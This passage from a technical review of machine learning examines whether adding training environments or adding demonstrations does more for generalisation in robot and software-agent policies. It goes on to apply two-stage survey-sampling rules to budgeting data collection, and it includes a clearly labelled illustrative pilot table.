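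Adding variety helped more than adding demonstrations in every comparison, but by very different margins. In Mouse Arrangement, extra demonstrations with the same eight mice helped almost as much as 24 new mice. The object tests took place in the room where people had recorded the demonstrations, so more demonstrations from that room probably still helped. When place and object both varied, extra demonstrations of the same eight pairs didn't help at all, and scores fell slightly, perhaps by chance. Too little training is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the policies with more data trained for more steps.

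Extra demonstrations stopped helping sooner when place and object varied together. The formula for two-stage sampling, $B/m + W/(mn)$, may explain this. More demonstrations in the same environment help little once $n$ is well above $W/B$. Changing the object as well as the place makes environments differ more, which raises $B$. If $B$ doubles and $W$ stays the same, extra demonstrations stop helping much at half as many per environment. Lin and colleagues similarly explain that each new pair of place and object brings more variety, so the policy depends less on repeated demonstrations.

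Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, which is about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In a separate dataset covering 16 places with four objects in each, increasing the number of demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 changed the score from 0.78 to 0.73 on Pour Water and from 0.66 to 0.63 on Mouse Arrangement.

Extra objects in the same place also lost their value as the number of places grew. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on recordings of skilled work, reports Pour Water scores across 16 places of 0.74 with one object in each and 0.73 with four. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one new object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials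 with new objects in new places.

These results cover only unseen environments, so they don't measure the generalisation gap. They also depend on a vision network pretrained on a large image collection. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch, the Pour Water score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Data from 32 places was enough for the robot to learn the task with pretrained vision, but not enough for it to learn both vision and the task, as the small Procgen networks had to do from 200 levels.

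### Why the choice of formula matters

Wu, Ma and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety in *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), but preferred a different formula. In their system, a separate detector draws a box around the target, and the policy learns to handle whatever is inside the box. For each of two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink, they recorded 100 demonstrations with each of 16 objects, spread over four places. They trained 76 policies on different numbers of objects and demonstrations per object, repeating the smaller selections with five random sets of objects. They tested each policy in an unseen place for 480 trials, 30 with each of 16 unseen objects.

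Scores rose with the number of objects, whatever the number of demonstrations per object. In the rubbish task, halving the demonstrations made a noticeable difference with four objects but hardly any with 16. Wu and colleagues fitted four formulas to the shortfall from a perfect score. An exponential fitted best in both tasks, and they concluded that performance levels off. A power law fitted less well but gave exponents of −0.76 and −0.72, close to several from Lin and colleagues' data.

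A power law for the shortfall from a perfect score approaches that score without passing it, so it is misleading of Wu and colleagues to contrast their bounded curve with a power law that grows without limit. The formulas differ in how fast they approach their ceiling and how high that ceiling is. The table illustrates this by extending four curves that all pass through a score of 0.18 with one object and 0.90 with 16.

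| Formula for the shortfall | Score with 16 objects | Predicted with 32 | Predicted with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, $a - b\ln X$ | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Exponential, $Ae^{-kX}$ | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Power law, $\beta X^{\alpha}$ | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Power law plus a permanent shortfall of 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The logarithmic curve soon predicts impossible scores. The other curves stay within bounds, but their predictions for the next 16 objects range from removing a quarter of the remaining shortfall to removing nine-tenths of it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to buy them.

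Five object counts, none above 16, are too few to show whether the shortfall is permanent. In the drinks task, the power law fitted almost as well as a formula with a permanent shortfall, after allowing for that formula's greater flexibility. Lin and colleagues' data go up to 32. In all six of their comparisons, the shortfall fell by 37% to 62% as the count rose from 16 to 32, with no sign yet of a ceiling below 1. Wu and colleagues' score also depends on speed, so a robot that always succeeds but works slowly would stay below 1 for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

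The choice of objects mattered too. Wu and colleagues trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects. Sets with more varied shapes gave markedly better results in the rubbish task, but the choice mattered much less in the drinks task, where shapes differ less.

### More homes and more simulated rooms

The company Physical Intelligence ran a larger study of how the number of training homes affects performance, using wheeled, two-armed robots. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a control model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, and trained each on the same number of distinct samples. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data, on chores such as putting dishes in the sink and making a bed.

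Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. Black and colleagues also trained a control version on data from the test rooms, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well.

However, all six versions had first trained on data from other robots, including stationary arms in many homes, so even the three-location version had data from more than three homes. Without that earlier training, both the 104-location model and the control did significantly worse. Black and colleagues didn't train a version on more recordings from the same few homes, so the experiment doesn't show how much those would have helped.

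In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of adding demonstrations and adding worlds, using a simulated robot that stacks cups. When they added demonstrations in a fixed set of worlds, success rose at first and then levelled off. When they kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations and raised the number of worlds from 10 to 1,000, success in 100 unseen scenes kept improving, even though with 1,000 worlds there was only one demonstration per world on average.

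The plateau in the fixed worlds appeared in familiar scenes as well as new ones, so a lack of variety can't fully explain it. Demonstrations that corrected the policy's own failures raised success above the plateau. This policy, like the humanoid robot that learned to fetch a bowl, seems to have needed a different kind of data as well as more scenes.

People wearing cameras can visit new places more cheaply than robots can. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) recorded people folding clothes and placing cups on saucers in up to 16 scenes, and varied the number of scenes separately from the amount of data. Once they had a moderate amount of data, recording more in the same scenes brought diminishing returns, while adding new scenes still reduced the models' error in predicting people's movements in unseen scenes. They did not run these models on a robot, and prediction error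 can be a poor guide to success. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, the policy with the lower prediction error scored 0.72 on the robot, while the one with the higher error scored 0.90.

*HumanScale* (2026) reports that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks widened as the amount of data from laboratory robots grew. With up to 5,000 hours of data, prediction error fell steadily to 0.0071 on familiar tasks but stayed near 0.025 on unfamiliar ones. The same amount of video recorded from people's own viewpoint lowered the error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.0204. Human and robot recordings also differ in ways other than variety, so variety may not explain all of this improvement.

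More hours of data do sometimes help with new cases. *Ego4WAM* (2026) kept the set of tasks fixed and increased human recordings from 1,000 hours to 4,000, which raised its generalisation score from 5.0 to 7.8. But although the tasks stayed the same, the extra 3,000 hours may well include new environments, with new rooms, objects and people. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes controlled studies of scaling in robot learning as rare, and few of them hold everything else constant.

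### Variety that helps less

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of variety in training data. They started with more than a million demonstrations by one type of robot and selected a tenth of them in three different ways. They pre-trained a model on each selection, then fine-tuned all three models on the same data for four tasks, including pouring water and making a sandwich.

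| Pre-training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks most relevant to the tests | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations from every task | 0.46 |

The selection from every task gave the best result, although 59% of its demonstrations contained the skills needed in the tests, compared with 71% for the most relevant tasks. With new objects and surroundings, it scored 0.13 higher than the selection with few scenes and 0.08 higher than the one with few tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that variety in scenes matters more than variety in skills when conditions change.

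Variety in robots mattered less. Shi and colleagues pre-trained a model on data from a single type of robot and compared it with an existing model of the same design, pre-trained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 types. After both were fine-tuned on a robot that was new to the first model, the first model averaged 0.43 and the existing one 0.38. This shows that a model can adapt to a new robot without pre-training on a variety of them. It doesn't show that variety in robots is harmful, because the two collections also differ in quality and content.

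Variety among demonstrators caused a more specific problem. Two people may move a cup along the same path at different speeds, so the same camera image is paired with two different action sequences. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict the usual speed in each situation, then adjusted the recordings to match that speed while keeping the different paths. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from using two and a half times as much pre-training data.

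Punamiya and colleagues, however, found that recording more people improved predictions for people not in the training data. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' result, because Punamiya and colleagues' model had to predict how a new person would move, which makes differences between people useful information. Shi and colleagues' robot only had to complete the task, and for that purpose the same differences can be a distraction.

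Adding objects and adding places also have different effects. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports experiments that improved an existing robot policy through practice. Training on more objects made the policy perform better than the original on both unseen objects and unseen scenes. Training on one object in as many as 16 scenes barely improved performance on unseen objects. A new object may need a different grip, which the policy can't learn by practising with the same object in more scenes.

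### When accuracy is the difficulty

For robots that never leave one workstation, the main problem is accuracy. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained diffusion policies in simulation to insert a peg into a hole, stack narrow blocks and roll a ball to a target. Positions varied at random, but the test cases came from the same range as the demonstrations, which is like testing a game-playing agent on new attempts at familiar levels. More demonstrations helped in this setting.

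Adding demonstrations helped less when the tolerance was tighter. At each tolerance, the failure rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations. With 10 millimetres of clearance around the peg, the exponent was −0.72, so ten times as many demonstrations would remove about 81% of failures. With 4 millimetres it was −0.19, and the same increase would remove only 35%. For block stacking, the corresponding figures are 45% and 13%.

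Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a given success rate at clearance $P$:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the smallest clearance the system could reach with any amount of data. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. If the logarithms are base 2, which makes the paper's two sets of fitted values roughly agree, the formula gives about 430 demonstrations for a 50% success rate at 10 millimetres, 1,900 at 5 millimetres and 7,300 at 4 millimetres. At 3 millimetres, outside the tested range, it gives nearly two million.

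Changes to the system moved this limit:

| Change to the peg task | Limit $c$ |
|---|---|
| Original system | 2.35 mm |
| No camera on the wrist | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less random variation in the scene | 1.00 mm |

The original demonstrator made extra alignment movements at the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with 5 millimetres of clearance. The more direct demonstrator succeeded about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. The clone learned better from these demonstrations, probably because similar images were no longer paired with conflicting actions.

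The last row suggests that when a task is hard because it requires accuracy, more variety increases the number of demonstrations needed. The original system, which had to handle objects of different sizes and orientations, needed more demonstrations to reach the same precision than one that faced only changes of position. Each result comes from a single training run in simulation, so the exact limits are uncertain. But the findings support Lin and colleagues' caution that 50 demonstrations per place-object pair may be too few for more delicate tasks.

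## Software agents: new environments against more trajectories

Language models now do office work by operating software. Some look at screenshots and click as a person would, while others call tools, which are functions a program makes available to the model, such as a flight search. Developers mostly train these agents in copies of applications, because a real website may require a login, limit visits or change between attempts. Language models can now build the copies too, so a laboratory can add dozens of environments, and several groups tested in 2026 whether that helps.

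### Environments, tasks and trajectories

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each application as one environment. They used language models to build 94 imitation websites, including ones modelled on Gmail, Slack and Jira, and added 16 desktop programs. Each task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a short program that scores the result from 0 to 1. In one spreadsheet task, the agent must pad five employee numbers with leading zeros. It earns 0.4 for the right formula in the first cell, 0.3 for similar formulas in the other four and 0.3 if every formula refers to the correct number.

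One application can support many tasks. The imitation mailbox, for instance, can start empty, with a project deadline approaching, or with a large backlog. The collection has 32,112 tasks, about 290 per application.

This section uses "environment" to mean a whole application, as studies of software agents do. Under the definition used so far, each of these tasks would be an environment, as each WebShop instruction was. A whole application is closer to a Procgen game than to one of its levels.

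A dataset can therefore grow through more attempts at the same task, more tasks in the same application, or more applications. The variance formula for two-stage sampling extends to this case. With $E$ environments, $K$ tasks in each and $n$ attempts at each task, the variance of an estimated average return is

$$\frac{A}{E} + \frac{B}{EK} + \frac{W}{EKn}$$

where $A$ is the variance between environments, $B$ the variance between tasks in the same environment, and $W$ the variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the last term and more tasks shrink the last two, while more environments shrink all three. As before, this is only a rough guide to training.

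### CUA-Gym's three training sets

Wang and colleagues varied environments and trajectories separately in an offline experiment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt tasks from the collection, kept only the trajectories with a perfect score, and used them to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by behavioural cloning. They tested the smaller model on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks that mostly involve desktop programs.

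| Training environments | 3,000 trajectories | 6,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Starting point | Not tested |
| 80 | Modest gain | Substantially larger further gain |

The study plots the three scores in a chart and describes the differences in these words. Another of its training runs gives a rough idea of how high the scores were. To prepare the same model for reinforcement learning, the researchers trained it to imitate 3,578 successful trajectories drawn from the full range of tasks. The model then scored about 53%, slightly below the 54.5% it had scored before this training, so imitating that many trajectories had apparently not yet improved it.

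Wang and colleagues conclude that "trajectory volume alone cannot substitute for diverse exposure". The three scores do not settle this claim because none is for 10 environments with 6,000 trajectories. If doubling the trajectories helped as much with 10 environments as with 80, that combination would score higher than 80 environments with 3,000 trajectories, and the conclusion would be wrong. If doubling them did nothing with 10 environments, the result would resemble the one from Procgen.

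According to the chart's caption, 80 environments with 6,000 trajectories beat 10 environments with 3,000, despite having a quarter as many trajectories per environment. But the larger set also had twice as many trajectories in total. Going from 10 environments to 80 is three doublings, while the trajectories doubled only once, so each doubling of environments brought less than a third of the gain from doubling the trajectories.

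Sampling error alone would hardly produce this pattern. Suppose that every trajectory came from a different task. In the formula above, doubling the trajectories would then reduce the variance by more than the extra 70 environments did only if $B + W$ were over 525 times as large as $A$. Other features of the experiment offer likelier explanations:

- With 80 environments and 3,000 trajectories, each environment supplied only about 38. Lin and colleagues found that robots' scores kept rising until about 50 demonstrations per place-object pair, so the data per environment may still have been too thin.
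- All three runs used the same training settings. If these included a fixed number of passes over the data, the larger dataset also meant twice as much training.
- The additional 3,000 trajectories may have come from new tasks, further attempts at old ones or a mixture, and the study doesn't specify which. New tasks would have made the data more diverse.
- The training environments came from the collection of imitation websites, and 70 more websites may teach an agent little about spreadsheets and code editors.

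Chance may also have contributed. OSWorld-Verified has roughly 360 tasks, so a score of 55% from a single run has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

A separate experiment with online reinforcement learning comes closer to testing fixed diversity. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks. Each update used 128 tasks with 16 new attempts at each, so training repeated the smallest set every 11 updates and the largest every 94. Although the agents kept producing new trajectories, those trained on 1,400 and 3,000 tasks levelled off fairly close to their starting score. With 12,000 tasks, the score rose highest and showed no sign of levelling off.

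Repeated practice on the same tasks therefore stopped helping sooner than new tasks did. The experiment can't show whether the new tasks needed to come from new applications, because the description doesn't include the number of applications in each set.

### Collections that grow to 2,000 environments

In *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an environment is a database and the tools that read and change it. A language-model agent gathered real web data on about 2,000 themes and wrote tools for each. After checks, 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools remained. The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested each version in four areas: database work, web search, function calling over several turns, and airline customer service.

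The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller gains beyond that. The web search score alone rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the rise in the average.

The 18.4% matches the average for Qwen3-8B, the model Dong and colleagues started from, before they trained it. In the full recipe, the model first imitates 40,000 trajectories from a stronger model, then practises on 5,000 tasks. Part of the improvement over the zero point therefore comes from training itself, and would probably appear with any reasonable set of environments.

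The account of this experiment gives the number of environments in each run but not the amount of data. If the total stayed at 5,000 practice tasks, the model had 500 per environment with 10 environments and between two and three with 1,978, and the result would be good evidence for environment diversity. If the number of tasks per environment stayed the same, the largest run had almost 200 times as much data as the run with 10 environments, and the result would be an ordinary scaling curve in which data and environments grow together.

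The four areas also give a favourable picture. The database test is one of five parts of the MCP-Mark benchmark. The final model scored 19.1% on it, up from 4.8%, but scored only 4.4% on GitHub tasks and 3.6% on Notion tasks, and stayed at 4.0% on browser tasks.

Dong and colleagues also chose new training data according to the model's weaknesses. They tested a 14-billion-parameter version on new tasks in a sample of environments, had another model diagnose its failures, and generated more training tasks for the environments where it did worst. Two rounds raised its score on the database test from 29.5% to 38.1%, and its scores on two other benchmarks by 3.4 and 5.2 points. These gains can't be credited only to extra tasks in familiar environments, because the method also enlarged some databases and tested the model in environments held back from training.

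In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used far fewer environments. They built 85 sets of tools with their own databases, in areas such as travel, finance and office work, and generated 2,575 training conversations. They then repeated the training with random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores for multi-turn function calling rose with the number of environments for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

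The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the researchers describe as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first gain would be larger even if every environment were equally useful. The description doesn't give the number of conversations in the smaller selections. If the researchers dropped only the conversations from the excluded environments, the selection of 50 had around 1,500 conversations, and the experiment changed both the amount of data and the number of environments.

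Xu and colleagues also compared their models with published ones trained on two other collections, EnvScaler and AWM. The table gives scores on the same multi-turn test.

| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 41.3 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
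| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 42.3 |

The collection with the most environments gave the smallest improvement at both sizes, so other differences between collections can outweigh a sixfold difference in the number of environments. Because the collections also differ in task realism and in how the models were trained, the result doesn't show that extra environments do harm.

### More environments, worse agents

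*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) found that adding environments can make an agent worse even when the total amount of data grows with them. The team assembled 200 visual puzzles and games, including small sudokus, sliding-car puzzles, mazes and poker. Software generates new instances of each, so here too an environment is like a whole Procgen game. They held out 30 environments for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images, with online reinforcement learning.

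Zhu and colleagues first kept the total at 7,680 training samples, each a puzzle instance that the model attempts 16 times. Performance went up and down as they added environments. With 160 environments, each gets only 48 samples, so the agents might have had too little practice in each one. To check, they repeated the experiment with 256 samples per environment, however many environments there were.

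Success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, although the larger run had more than two and a half times as much data. On new instances from the training environments, success peaked at 66.3% with 40 environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. The smaller sets of environments were subsets of the larger ones, so the added environments seem to have interfered with what the agent learned from the original ones.

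The heights of these curves are hard to reconcile with the study's other results. On what the researchers describe as the same 30 unseen environments, the best version of this model solved 22.1% of the puzzles that need a single answer and scored 16.8% of the maximum in games that take several turns. A difference in how they measured success could explain this, so the rise and fall of the curve is more informative than its peak value.

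The same study also includes a test of more data from fixed environments, though Zhu and colleagues don't present it as one. They trained on all 170 available environments twice, once with 7,680 samples in total and once with 256 per environment, or 43,520 in total. The table shows scores on new instances from 30 of the training environments and from the 30 unseen ones.

| Test | 7,680 samples | 43,520 samples |
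|---|---|---|
| Training environments, single answer | 25.4 | 33.1 |
| Unseen environments, single answer | 17.6 | 20.5 |
| Training environments, several turns | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Unseen environments, several turns | 8.3 | 9.8 |

On single-answer puzzles, scores rose in both the training and the new environments, but the gap between them grew from 7.8 to 12.6 points. The model had scored about the same on both before training, so the gap isn't due to harder test puzzles. In multi-turn games, both scores rose slightly and the gap hardly changed. More tasks from the same environments thus raised scores in new environments without closing the gap, as more transitions did in Procgen. The larger run also involved almost six times as much training.

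### Gradient conflict

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would most improve its performance. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for environment $i$. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes performance in another environment $j$ by approximately

$$\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

The researchers measured agreement between the two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the cosine is negative, and training in one environment makes the agent worse in the other.

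One study compared two versions of six puzzles, one with images and one with the same information as text. For each version, it trained a separate model on each puzzle and one model on all six. With text, the mixed model averaged 69.5% and the separate models averaged 70.4%. With images, the mixed model averaged 43.2% and the separate models 48.4%. On the image version of sudoku, the mixed model scored 59.1%, compared with 72.9% for the model trained only on sudoku. Several pairs of gradients were also strongly opposed in the image version, although the puzzles' rules were the same in both versions.

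Conflict may not be the only reason. All the runs used the same total number of samples, so the mixed model trained on a sixth as many samples of each puzzle as a separate model did. Having fewer samples could lower performance more with images, where the model has to learn to interpret the picture as well as solve the puzzle.

For some pairs of environments, training on either one greatly improved performance on the other. A model trained only on reading a grid of numbers in a spiral improved from 25.0% to 47.3% at rotating such grids, slightly better than the model trained on rotation itself. Training on tic-tac-toe questions lowered the rotation score to 22.1%. Adding an environment can therefore help or hurt an agent, depending on what the agent already trains on.

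### Choosing 30 environments

The researchers' selection method tries to cover many abilities with few environments. For each environment, they collected 40 trajectories, half from the small model and half from a stronger one. GPT-5 split the trajectories into steps such as identifying the target's position, and merged equivalent steps from all 200 environments into 72 core abilities. The method then adds one environment at a time to the chosen set $S$, always taking the environment $e$ with the highest value of

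$$\text{new abilities}(e, S) - \text{similarity}(e, S) - \text{conflict}(e, S)$$

Similarity is how closely the abilities of $e$ match those of the most similar chosen environment. Conflict is the size of the most negative cosine between the gradient for $e$ and the gradient for any chosen environment, or zero if no cosine is negative. Selection stops once the chosen environments cover all 72 abilities, which took 30 environments.

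The table compares training sets on the unseen environments. Every trained model had 7,680 samples.

| Training set | Environments | Single answer | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All available | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random selection | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Varied descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Varied program code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Selection without the conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
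| Selection without the similarity term | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| Full selection | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Ignoring conflict lowered scores most in multi-turn games, where the model did worse than it had before training. On puzzles with a single answer, choosing environments with varied descriptions was no better than choosing at random, so a collection can look diverse without requiring diverse skills. The researchers selected environments using only the 4-billion-parameter model's gradients, but the selection also worked for an 8-billion-parameter model and for one from a different family.

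The advantage may be somewhat overstated. The list of 72 abilities came from all 200 environments, including the 30 test environments, so the method selected for abilities that the test would require. The differences are also small. With 2,000 single-answer test puzzles, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, before allowing for variation between training runs.

Better use of the same 30 environments also helped. Zhu and colleagues began training with written descriptions of the images and rules, then removed these descriptions in stages while making the puzzles larger. This raised the score in unseen multi-turn games from 12.2 to 16.8 without increasing the training budget.

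### Pretraining, practice and familiar tests

A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about email, spreadsheets and databases, whereas Mediratta and colleagues' Procgen networks started from random weights. The model has therefore learned from more than the 10 environments in a fine-tuning set, and a few thousand trajectories may mainly teach it how to issue clicks and tool calls. That would make additional trajectories more valuable than additional environments at first, as in CUA-Gym's imitation experiment.

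Most of these agents also trained online, so they could learn from their own mistakes. Among the experiments that varied the number of environments, only CUA-Gym's relied entirely on recorded behaviour, and those recordings showed a different model's successful attempts.

The tests also differ from Procgen's, because software agents are usually tested on a public benchmark that may share applications with the training set. CUA-Gym's tasks follow OSWorld's format exactly, and its full collection includes the same spreadsheet program and code editor as OSWorld. Reinforcement learning on this collection raised OSWorld-Verified scores by 7.6 points for the smaller of two models and 10.4 for the larger. On WebArena, whose websites were not in the training set, the smaller model gained 3.7 points and the larger 2.0.

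As a collection grows from 10 environments to 2,000, it becomes more likely to include one close to a benchmark's applications. Hidaoui and colleagues' theorem about the nearest training task would predict an improvement from that environment even if the others added nothing. Removing the environments most similar to the benchmark and repeating the training would test this explanation. If the scores held up, the improvement would come more from the breadth of the collection than from a few close matches.

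## How to spend a data collection budget

A team that can afford more recordings has to decide how many environments to record in and how many trajectories to record in each. Survey statisticians solved a simple version of this problem for interviewers who travel between villages. Their rule is a reasonable first guess, which the team can then correct for a trained policy by running a small pilot.

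### The allocation rule

Let $c_{\text{env}}$ be the cost of adding an environment and $c_{\text{traj}}$ the cost of recording one trajectory there. For robots, *Physical AI* includes setup, calibration, recording time, resets and rejected recordings among the costs. A team pays for setup and calibration mostly once per environment, and for the rest with each trajectory. If the team records $n$ trajectories per environment, a budget $C$ covers $m = C/(c_{\text{env}} + n\,c_{\text{traj}})$ environments.

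The variance of an estimated average return is $B/m + W/(mn)$, where $B$ is the variance between environments and $W$ the variance within them. Substituting for $m$ gives

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(B\,c_{\text{env}} + W\,c_{\text{traj}} + n\,B\,c_{\text{traj}} + \frac{W\,c_{\text{env}}}{n}\right)$$

Only the last two terms depend on $n$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{env}}}{c_{\text{traj}}} \times \frac{W}{B}}$$

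With $W/B = 9$, the best number of trajectories per environment is 30 if a new environment costs 100 times as much as a trajectory, and 6 if it costs four times as much. The table shows what a budget equal to the cost of 26,000 trajectories would achieve at the 100-to-1 cost ratio, with $B = 1$.

| Trajectories per environment | Environments | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 0.0389 |
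| 15 | 226 | 0.0071 |
| 30 | 200 | 0.0065 |
| 60 | 162 | 0.0071 |
| 300 | 65 | 0.0158 |

Recording half or twice the best number raises the variance by only about 9%, so rough estimates of the costs and of $W/B$ are good enough. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, also found that missing the optimum added little error in household surveys from eight countries. In Haiti, interviewers questioned 33 women per area instead of the calculated optimum of 13, which raised the standard error by an estimated 11%.

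The best $n$ doesn't depend on the budget, so a team whose budget doubles should visit twice as many environments and record the same number of trajectories in each. The lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) list exceptions at the extremes. If the formula gives an $n$ below one, the team should record one trajectory in each environment. If the budget covers more environments than exist, the team should use them all.

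The rule minimises the error in measuring a fixed policy, which is a different problem from training one. For a player who always acts the same way in a deterministic game level, $W$ is zero and the rule allots one attempt per level, even if that is too few to learn from. The robots in Lin and colleagues' study kept improving up to about 50 demonstrations per place-object pair. The rule also assumes that the team draws environments at random, although the team could often do better by choosing them.

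### A pilot with four training runs

A pilot study can test whether a policy needs more environments or more trajectories. Suppose a team has recorded 40 trajectories in each of 24 kitchens. It sets aside eight kitchens for testing and trains on subsets of the data from the other 16. The table gives made-up test returns for four such runs.

| Training kitchens | 10 trajectories each | 40 trajectories each |
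|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The team will add to the full dataset, so the gains measured as the data approached its full size matter most. With 16 kitchens, doubling the number of trajectories twice raised test return by 0.06, or 0.03 per doubling. With 40 trajectories per kitchen, doubling the number of kitchens twice raised it by 0.24, or 0.12 per doubling.

Doubling the kitchens also costs more than doubling the trajectories again, because both require recording 640 more trajectories but only the first requires setting up 16 new kitchens. If setting up a kitchen costs as much as recording 100 trajectories, doubling the kitchens costs 3.5 times as much for about four times the gain, so it is only slightly better value. If setting one up costs as much as recording four trajectories, doubling the kitchens is far better value. Gains usually shrink as a dataset grows,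 so the team should repeat the comparison after each large purchase.

Returns in the training kitchens help to identify the shortage:

| Training return | Test return | Likely shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Low, but rises with more trajectories | Rises with it | Trajectories |
| High | Low, but rises with more environments | Environments |
| High | Low, and rises with neither | Environments of a different kind, because the current ones may share a misleading cue |
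| Low, and rises with neither | Low | Better demonstrations, missing inputs or a different learning method |

For a larger pilot, a team can follow Wu and colleagues, who doubled the number of objects and the share of demonstrations per object at each step. They left out combinations with 50 or fewer demonstrations in total. The team should also repeat the smaller selections with different random sets of kitchens, as Wu and colleagues did with objects, because four kitchens may by chance be unusually easy or alike. Each run should train until its validation return stops improving, rather than for a fixed number of passes over the data.

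A pilot also needs enough test environments. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives the example of a 14-site pilot that must estimate a percentage to within 10 points. Testing 51 people per site is enough if 10% of the variance lies between sites, but no number per site is enough if 15% does. Comparing two policies in the same test environments is easier, because a hard environment lowers both scores.

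Choosing tests carefully can reduce the number of trials needed. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 2,331 trials on a physical robot, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. They then simulated a tester who fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses each new trial for the information it should add. With a budget of 100 trials, this method typically matched the accuracy of random testing while using 20 to 40 fewer trials.

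### Splitting the data by environment

All these comparisons depend on keeping whole environments out of training. Many teams instead shuffle their trajectories and hold out a random tenth. With 50 trajectories from each of 200 environments, that leaves about 45 from each in the training set. The test measures how well the policy handles new attempts in familiar environments, so a large generalisation gap can go unnoticed.

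*Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* shows how misleading such a check can be. Its models predict outcomes for patients on a slow form of dialysis and are scored by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A model trained at UCLA scored 0.835 on held-out UCLA patients but 0.633 on patients at Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles hospital. The study reports the opposite pattern for a model trained at Cedars-Sinai, so a single pair of sites is a poor guide to how large a drop to expect.

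A team needs separate validation environments for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Otherwise it may select the policy that has best memorised its training environments. The validation environments should differ from the training environments in the same way that the environments in use will. If the policy will be used in new hospitals, the team should hold out whole hospitals, not just wards, because two wards in one hospital may share equipment, staff and habits.

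### Estimating the value of each factor

When a pilot shows that a policy needs more environments, the team still has to choose which ones. Zhu and colleagues chose software environments by the abilities each one requires. For robots, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a policy would gain from more variation in each factor, such as lighting, camera position or table height.

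They start with a dataset in which each demonstration varies one factor. To estimate the value of factor $i$, they remove the demonstrations that vary it, put them back in stages and train a policy at each stage. They then fit the success rate with

$$\Phi_i(n) = 1 - a\,(n + n_{\text{other}})^{b}, \qquad b < 0$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations that vary factor $i$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ is the number of all the others. Four values of $n$ are often enough for a usable fit. Extending the curve predicts the gain from spending the next $K$ demonstrations on that factor. To save training runs, Zha and colleagues usually group the factors in pairs, which reduces the work for five factors to 12 policies.

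The table shows average success over five simulated tasks after each method had chosen the extra demonstrations.

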